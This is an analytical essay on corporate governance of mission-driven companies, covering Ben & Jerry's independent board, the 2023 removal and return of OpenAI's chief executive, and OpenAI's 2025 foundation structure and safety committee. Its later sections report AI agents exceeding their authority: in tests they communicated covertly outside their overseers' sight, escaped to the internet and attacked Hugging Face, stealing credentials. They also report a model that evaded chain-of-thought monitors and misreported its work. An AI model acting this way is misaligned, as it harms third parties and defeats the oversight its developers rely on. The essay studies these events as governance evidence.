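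The events since December 2025 are harder for Fried and Reiter to explain, since Magnum removed supposedly unaccountable directors by amending the bylaws. They reply that whether this was legal is disputed, and that for over four years everyone had acted as if the directors could not be removed. If the courts uphold the eligibility rules, owners will be able to remove guardians like these easily, and future guardians will be more likely to do too little.

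### Two quiet decades and a sample of three

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student research note in the *NYU Journal of Law & Business*, takes a more favorable view of the same board. It compares Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the classified-ads site Craigslist, and concludes that control of the board's seats was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission and protected it far better than contractual commitments did. Mission statements, general veto rights and caps on investors' returns offered little protection. Van den Hoek still calls the case a cautionary tale and thinks the founders decided the company's fate when they sold it.

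The note appeared before Magnum removed the directors, so its finding now needs qualifying. The independent directors kept their seats for 25 years under one owner but lost them within weeks under the next. Van den Hoek mostly agrees with Fried and Reiter on the facts but disagrees about which outcomes should count in judging the arrangement. Fried and Reiter judge it by how its largest fight ended. If the directors' account is right, the factory that stayed open in 2008 should count too.

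The board's formal structure also survives, with new directors. The company told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026) that it had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights and run a campaign called "Fudge Fascism", but Cohen says the brand has shied away from criticising the Trump administration. Magnum has no reason to oppose causes that help to sell ice cream, so the new directors can show how independent they are only when a cause costs Magnum money.

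Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Patagonia, which has no such investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation wants much the same things as the investors. This definition is sensible, but it selects the companies where a fight was most likely. Investors could not remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both arrangements broke down in public. If each arrangement had an even chance of breaking down, both would do so a quarter of the time. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before it broke down and OpenAI's lasted four, which is about one breakdown for every 12 years of operation. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail. Fried told Gioino that an arrangement has to work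 for the long term, under successors who may be less congenial than the people there now.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is least useful for deciding how much risk to accept. If its guardians do too little, the company takes fewer political stands, whereas many people could die if an AI developer's guardians do too little. The public, facing that danger, might reasonably accept more costly mistakes by guardians than Unilever's investors would. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's investors cannot remove its guardians.

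The way Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's directors applies more directly to AI. If an AI developer's safety directors could block the release of a model but not its sale, the executives could sell the model to a partner, which could release it the next day. The directors would also need a veto over transfers and a clear right to enforce it in court. Castel held that Ben & Jerry's directors mostly lacked such a right.

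Fried and Reiter use "accountability" to mean that investors can replace the guardians. That power would probably have prevented the 2021 fight, but it would also let investors dismiss a guardian for refusing a profitable but dangerous release. Guardians could answer to someone else, such as a state attorney general, as the directors of charities do. Ben & Jerry's could also have written fixed terms for directors into the 2000 agreement. The board would then have turned over regularly, and Magnum would have had less excuse to impose a term limit when it wanted to remove the chair.

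## OpenAI in November 2023: the board that removed its chief executive

OpenAI's directors, unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, had the power to choose and dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, the co-founder who had led the company through the launch of ChatGPT. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

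### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that ran on donations. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Computing power soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees, and it left the nonprofit's board in control of the whole group. (It simplified this structure in 2025.)

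Investors and employees could profit only up to a cap that each negotiated in advance, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts the cap at up to 100 times the money invested. At that rate, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching the cap. For years to come, investors would have almost as much reason to want profit as in an ordinary company.

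On paper, OpenAI's mission came before profit. The partnership agreement for one subsidiary gave the nonprofit's charitable purposes priority over profit, and OpenAI told investors on its website to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". According to OpenAI's description of the 2019 structure, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where profit and the mission might conflict.

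Three of the board's six members in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board elected its own members, so investors could not vote these directors out. The three were independent of investors as well as executives, which is more than any stock exchange requires. But as McCauley later testified, the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

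### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the other four directors announced that Altman was leaving both his job and the board. OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours, writing to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit". Three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

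Over the weekend Microsoft played a central part in talks to bring Altman back. McCauley testified that directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. They also replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

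On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. Nearly all of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake that week. OpenAI had arranged for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but investors were now pulling out and considering valuing the company's equity at zero.

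On Tuesday the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

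The share sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the old price could sell them for about $2.8 million.

### What the directors knew

The board explained publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Much of the detail came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission went to trial. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of the dismissal was true.

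Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long gathering evidence for the board. He put together a 52-page document at the directors' request. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

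McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner also described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single offence. She said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company planned to release ChatGPT without telling it. Boeing's board had a similar problem before 2019, because executives there also chose when to report on safety.

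Murati agreed with much of this. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. But she said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared OpenAI would collapse. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", so she may have changed her mind. Musk's lawyer opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and then pressed him about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

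Several of these witnesses had reasons to slant their testimony. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati and Sutskever run their own AI companies. Sutskever's evidence deserves more weight than the others' because he still held about $7 billion of OpenAI and stood to lose money if his testimony damaged the company.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, but not the report, and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

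WilmerHale found that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him. According to the summary, their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

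The review's finding on safety is hard to reconcile with what the former directors have said. McCauley testified that people had growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner said in December 2023 that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. These accounts are consistent only if the finding means that no particular dangerous product led to the dismissal. That may well be true, but such a serious loss of trust is still a safety problem, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports cannot tell whether the next model is safe.

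At the trial, Musk's lawyer also made a more specific allegation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Assuming those facts were right, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If Altman did this and the directors knew about it when they voted, the review's finding on safety was too broad.

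The accounts also differ on how carefully the board acted. In its announcement, the board described "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale found that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever's year of preparation is consistent with that finding, since one director can spend a year collecting evidence before the board decides in a hurry.

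WilmerHale said the board's announcement accurately described the directors' reasons, which means the directors believed Altman had misled them. The summary does not settle the most important question, whether he had. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had lied to the previous directors would have been very awkward for them. The review may still have been right, but outsiders cannot check it without the report.

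### Tallarita's five lessons

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) two weeks after Altman's return. He drew five lessons from the episode and added a warning.

He began by arguing that a company serious about a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance and has to limit the power of both its investors and its executives. OpenAI had done a good deal to limit its investors, who had no votes, but much less to limit a chief executive whom the staff would follow if he left.

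Tallarita also expected even inventive structures to give way to the profit motive through amoral drift. Hart and Zingales, who coined the term, explained it in 2017 with the example of a takeover. Suppose a company refuses to pollute, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers 10% more than the shares are worth. A shareholder with $10,000 of stock might give up the extra $1,000 if her decision alone would keep the company clean. But she is one of thousands and her choice will hardly affect the result, so she sells. If enough shareholders think the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them would have preferred a clean company. Directors who expect such a bid may have the company pollute first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder.

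Nobody could buy OpenAI's nonprofit in this way, but Microsoft could hire its people. Matteo Gatti, a law professor, reported in a June 2024 review of Tallarita's article for Jotwell that Tallarita saw this as buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. However strict a company's rules are, a competitor can hire its staff and gain what they know without adopting those rules. Tallarita added that a company with an airtight ban on chasing profit would raise less money than a competitor with a vaguer one. The drift can therefore happen across the industry even if no single company changes its goals, because the strict companies fall behind.

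Tallarita's third lesson was that independence does not give directors a reason to pursue the social goal. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner gained nothing from OpenAI making more money or from it being safe. They acted anyway, so they must have had motives of their own, but a company cannot count on always finding such people. He suggested that outsiders scrutinise the board's decisions and that directors have incentives tied to the social goal.

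He also thought the best hope for private control of AI safety was to make safety profitable. This is promising where customers or insurers will pay for a safer product, but it does not help much with a disaster large enough to destroy the developer.

Tallarita's last lesson was that directors should be at a suitable "cognitive distance" from AI developers, meaning a difference in how the two groups see AI's risks. Directors who think exactly like the developers will overlook the same risks, while those who think too differently may not follow the discussion. According to Board Agenda, he thought the board that dismissed Altman may have been too close to the developers because so many of its members were AI experts. The business people who replaced them could also be too close, presumably because they see the company much as its managers do. He also wanted boards to reward directors for putting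 in time and keeping an open mind.

The idea is sensible but hard to apply to OpenAI. The board's problem in 2023 was that its directors did not know what was happening, and a different mix of directors would have got their information from the same chief executive.

### When a board can no longer stop the system

Tallarita's warning starts from an idea in the economics of contracts. No contract can cover everything, so somebody needs the right to decide when something unexpected happens. In a company, this is usually the board, and the right is valuable because the board controls the company's assets. Directors can close a factory or recall a drug that turns out to be dangerous.

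If nobody can shut down an AI system, the board's right to control it is worthless, because even a unanimous vote to turn it off would have no effect. Tallarita concluded that governments would have to impose controls like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and that good corporate governance could help only until then.

A company can also lose control of a model if thieves copy it or the company publishes it for anyone to download, and the board cannot then recall it. Directors therefore have real power over a model mainly before release, when they depend most on what the executives tell them.

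### Shares that turn employees into investors

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter builds on Tallarita's argument by examining who pushed OpenAI towards profit. OpenAI had guarded against shareholders, but they had little to do with Altman's return. The pressure came from employees and Microsoft, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", meaning people or firms that have a large share in future profits and that the company cannot do without. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

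Start-ups pay employees in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An employee who only draws a salary has good reason to prefer a stable company that takes few risks, but one with a large block of shares may prefer a risky plan because the gain is enormous if it works. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore took influence away from one group with a financial interest and gave it to another, their employees, who could do them more harm.

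The chapter considers several remedies, including giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. It favors having an outside assessor measure safety, since a board that is itself drifting might set easy targets. Three years is also too short if the danger is decades away.

A company could instead borrow money and pay people in cash. It would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would carry low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Both would give profit-minded shareholders a reason to protect the mission, but few investors are likely to buy these bonds.

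Bonuses for safety would have to be very large to matter in a week like the one in November 2023. Suppose a fifth of an employee's shares had depended on safety goals. If her $1 million stake grew to $2.8 million and she lost that fifth, she would still have about $2.2 million.

The chapter describes its account of OpenAI as partly speculation, but later events fit the idea of drift. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. By the end of 2024 the company had dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

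### Gatti's case for specific obligations

Gatti accepts most of Tallarita's argument and asks what a company could specify in advance. He argues that broad discretion works tolerably well for investors because managers have many other incentives to serve them, such as their pay, the need to raise money and the threat of a takeover, but that managers have no comparable incentives to pursue a social goal. He thinks that unless someone finds a way to change those incentives, the only workable approach is to write more specific social obligations into the company's contracts.

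He sees two problems. Lawyers draft these contracts for paying clients, usually managers or investors, so nobody involved represents the public. There are also few precedents to copy. He lists possibilities such as letting affected groups appoint directors who can veto sensitive decisions, giving those groups a right to sue on the company's behalf, and narrowing the charter clauses that excuse directors from damages.

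A specific obligation could have helped OpenAI's directors a good deal. The board said its chief executive had been "not consistently candid", but gave no details that people could check. If OpenAI's rules had required executives to give the board the safety tests 14 days before any release, launching ChatGPT without telling the directors would have been a clear breach, a year before the dismissal. The directors could then have explained their decision to the staff in one sentence without revealing who had complained.

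The rule would not have kept the staff at OpenAI, though. California, where the company is based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise not to hire its people, but such promises between employers can break competition law.

### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale agreed. There are four main explanations for why they could not make the dismissal last.

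The simplest explanation is that the directors communicated badly. They gave important partners no advance notice, and their announcement left staff guessing about what Altman had done. Altman and Brockman were free to give their own version. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, which suggests that they had not planned for the staff's reaction. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by governance lawyers, adds that many people around OpenAI seem not to have understood how much authority the nonprofit's board had. But giving notice would also have been risky, because Microsoft could have warned Altman and started negotiating before the vote.

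A related explanation is that the directors did not show the staff their evidence. Sutskever's 52-page document might have changed some minds, but it probably would not have persuaded several hundred people who knew less than he and Murati did. Sutskever wrote it and still voted to bring Altman back, and Murati, who had seen much of the conduct herself, testified that she wanted him to remain. By then both had reason to think that the company might not survive without him.

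The employees' financial interest surely mattered, since the dismissal threatened a share sale that was about to make many of them rich. It is hard to say how much it mattered, because loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and fear for the company would also have led people to sign the letter. Nearly everyone signed, so one cannot separate these motives by comparing employees who had large shareholdings with those who did not.

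The best explanation is that Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power, had promised to hire all the staff. Unhappy employees at most companies can protest, but they cannot move together to a firm like that. Microsoft's offer made the staff's letter a threat that could have emptied OpenAI within weeks. The CLS Blue Sky post compares the employees to an informal union. Better communication might have kept more people on the directors' side, but the directors would have had to win over enough of them before Monday.

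Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Lawyers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog ask whether destroying OpenAI could have been consistent with its mission. It might have been if the work had stopped, but many of the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

Fried and Reiter consider the episode a defeat for the directors' own cause, and they point out that some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. That is a fair judgment of the decision to dismiss Altman in the way they did. By Tuesday, though, taking him back in exchange for an outside review, a seat for D'Angelo and a few months with Altman off the board may have been the best deal the directors could get for the mission.

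## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. This power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive and may be easier to use.

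In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI twice paused training and then held back a new model. Almost nothing is public about the safety committee's role in these events.

### A public benefit corporation under a foundation

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, and she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan. OpenAI then offered to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general let this plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted their conditions.

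CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the foundation received about 26% of the PBC, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, and the old cap on investors' profits is gone. Through a special class of shares, called Class N, the foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. It therefore controls the whole board with about a quarter of the equity, much as Zuckerberg controls Meta's board with a smaller stake. The foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares, which would end that control.

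The stake also gives the foundation a reason to want OpenAI to grow. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. A 10% rise in OpenAI's value would add about $20 billion that the foundation could spend on curing diseases or its other causes, which could tempt even directors who are not greedy.

### What the attorneys general required

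The most important condition is that the PBC's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025), and Delaware obtained the same commitment.

This rule is much stricter than the usual one for a PBC, whose directors balance a public benefit against profit. In the $10 billion release example, an OpenAI director would have to consider the expected loss to society, not the shareholders' expected gain. The director would also have to disregard the foundation's own $20 billion incentive, since the foundation is a shareholder too.

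The rule has two weaknesses. First, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue, so outsiders don't know whether the rule covers, for example, a launch date or the monitoring budget. Second, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is not the same as being careful. A director could sincerely argue that an early release does more good than harm, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

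Other conditions protect the Safety and Security Committee. It must remain a committee of the foundation, not the PBC, and a contract between the two organizations gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require new safeguards or halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation must tell California's attorney general before materially changing these powers.

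The attorneys general also wanted some directors who do not help run the business. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and at least one other foundation director had to be off it within a year of the restructuring. The rest may serve on both boards, but those who do must take annual training on their separate duties, although one of the trainers is the PBC's compliance chief. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies, as boards do under stock exchange rules.

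California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to its mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

He can hire experts to review the first three or the move, and the foundation must pay their reasonable costs. He has no express veto, so he would have to persuade the foundation or go to court.

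The agreement is weakest on enforcement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, but a future attorney general who cared less about AI could give it. California also has an interest in keeping OpenAI happy. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion for the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

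Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is some evidence that the nonprofit had tried, although his reinstatement supports Weissman's pessimism.

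### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the attorneys general had largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

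The release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 shows how a decision is meant to move through the company. OpenAI's staff first test the model. The company's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging dangerous abilities. One way for a model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used two previously unknown flaws in one test, and in another broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

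An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI has not said who made that decision for Astra. It announced only that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which meant the model met the company's own standard.

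The committee can still halt a release at this point, and with Astra it had a plausible reason to do so. As one of its safeguards, OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

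OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A committee could reasonably have accepted this explanation or asked for another month of work on the monitors. Neither post mentions the committee, so the posts do not show whether it discussed the problem.

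The committee gets most of its information from the people it supervises. OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases. Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The committee is better placed than the 2023 board, some of whose members learned of ChatGPT's release after it had happened. But if executives don't tell the PBC's directors about a failed test, Kolter's right to the same information won't help him learn of it. The memorandum does not require staff to report serious incidents to the committee by a deadline or give outside testers a way to contact the committee.

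The foundation could use a stronger right to fill these gaps. The PBC must supply, free of charge, the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could demand a team of engineers to read test results for the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it has hired people to make grants. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, about 3% of the $1 billion the foundation planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving.

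Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two release delays, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. In 2025 he had declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

This testimony, given under oath, is the best evidence that the committee has real influence, and it partly answers Weissman. By asking for missing data, the committee did what Boeing's board failed to do before 2019. But Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain relays it, does not explain when or why the committee asked for the two delays. A company can easily accept a three-day delay, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would accept a six-month delay while a competitor launched.

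### Who sits on the committee

When Fortune described the committee in late 2025, Kolter was the only one of its four members not on the PBC's board. The other members named in 2024 were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

Directors who serve on both boards may discuss a launch as a business plan and review its safety in the same week. The mission-only rule applies to them on both boards, so the formal conflict is smaller than it looks. But they may find it awkward to stop a launch they have spent months helping to plan. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

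The two boards shared nearly all their directors until September 2026. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, took seats on both boards, and Not For Private Gain objected that each runs a company that is an important OpenAI customer. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its directors were no more constrained than those of 2023. Fried did not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he worried about their successors.

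The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director and a member of the safety committee on September 9. According to the foundation's announcement, he only observes the PBC's board and has no vote there, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second separate director, about seven weeks before the deadline.

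Christiano also kept a government post when he joined. Axios described his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, in the past tense, but the foundation's announcement calls him a current senior adviser there. Under the announced terms, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He therefore won't judge OpenAI's models for the government while he supervises them for the foundation. The government also loses one of its experts for evaluating any company's models, which is the work he knows best.

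In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

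A director with these beliefs has his own reason to stop a dangerous release. Tallarita thought independence alone could not give a director such a reason. He also knows the technology well enough to question a test report. But he is one member of the committee, and all its members serve part-time.

### Who decided what in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose from OpenAI's own tests. Not For Private Gain sets out the sequence from OpenAI's reports and press accounts. By May 12, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside its systems. Staff noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. In late June they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, inadvertently erasing the message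 board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.

The agents then found another way to communicate and to reach the internet. Over a weekend in July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private files. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

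OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and holding back larger runs for longer. In late September it disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including unauthorised visits to government websites. It then paused training of its most advanced models again and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

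On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, which helps customers but also makes an agent more likely to push past a restriction.

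| Decision | Who took or explained it publicly |
|---|---|
| Let the test continue, June 27 | Staff handling the alert, who advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| Restart the cybersecurity tests, July 7 | OpenAI, without naming anyone |
| Pause some training for two weeks after the attack | OpenAI, as "we" |
| Restart the large training run, August 28 | OpenAI, as "we" |
| Release Astra, September 3 | OpenAI, as "we" |
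| Pause training again, late September | OpenAI, without naming anyone |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Saachi Jain explained it for OpenAI |

The public record does not show that the committee took, approved or opposed any of these decisions. Its only known role is in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI said the committee would oversee. The committee may have pressed for every pause in private, or learned of the pauses afterwards. It may also not have needed to act because the executives were already doing what it wanted.

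A committee can also influence a company without issuing an order. If Jain's team expected Kolter to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, it had a good reason to reject the model first. Outsiders could not distinguish that from a decision in which the committee played no part.

The decisions of June and July are more troubling than those of September. In September, OpenAI made a cautious choice to hold back a model, which is the kind of decision the committee exists to review. The damage at Hugging Face came from a model still in testing, before any release decision. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have required OpenAI to keep the tests shut down after the July 4 crash, but only if someone had told it about the crash. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did.

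Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies put money ahead of mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI lost time against its competitors in the autumn through two pauses and a delayed product, which is some evidence against that view. It is not a clear counterexample, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another attack like July's could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. A stronger test will be whether the committee halts a profitable model that is popular with customers and dangerous mainly to people who don't use it.

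OpenAI's written rules are also out of date. The company last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without adding them. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework.

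In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it violates this framework. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first document. It applies largely to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The committee's power to go beyond the company's own thresholds therefore matters a good deal, since those thresholds may be out of date or may not cover the risk at hand.

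### Who can enforce the mission after Musk's defeat

Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept to its charitable mission or settle whether a donor who sued in time could enforce that mission. It is also not an endorsement of the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025.

The attorneys general remain the main enforcers. Jennings's office describes her as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". California's office is entitled to meet senior people from the PBC every quarter and members of a foundation committee twice a year. That is more regular contact than most charity regulators have with any organization. California's office can also go to court over a breach of the memorandum. But both offices learn about safety mainly from OpenAI,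 and neither has to tell the public what it hears or why it chose not to act.

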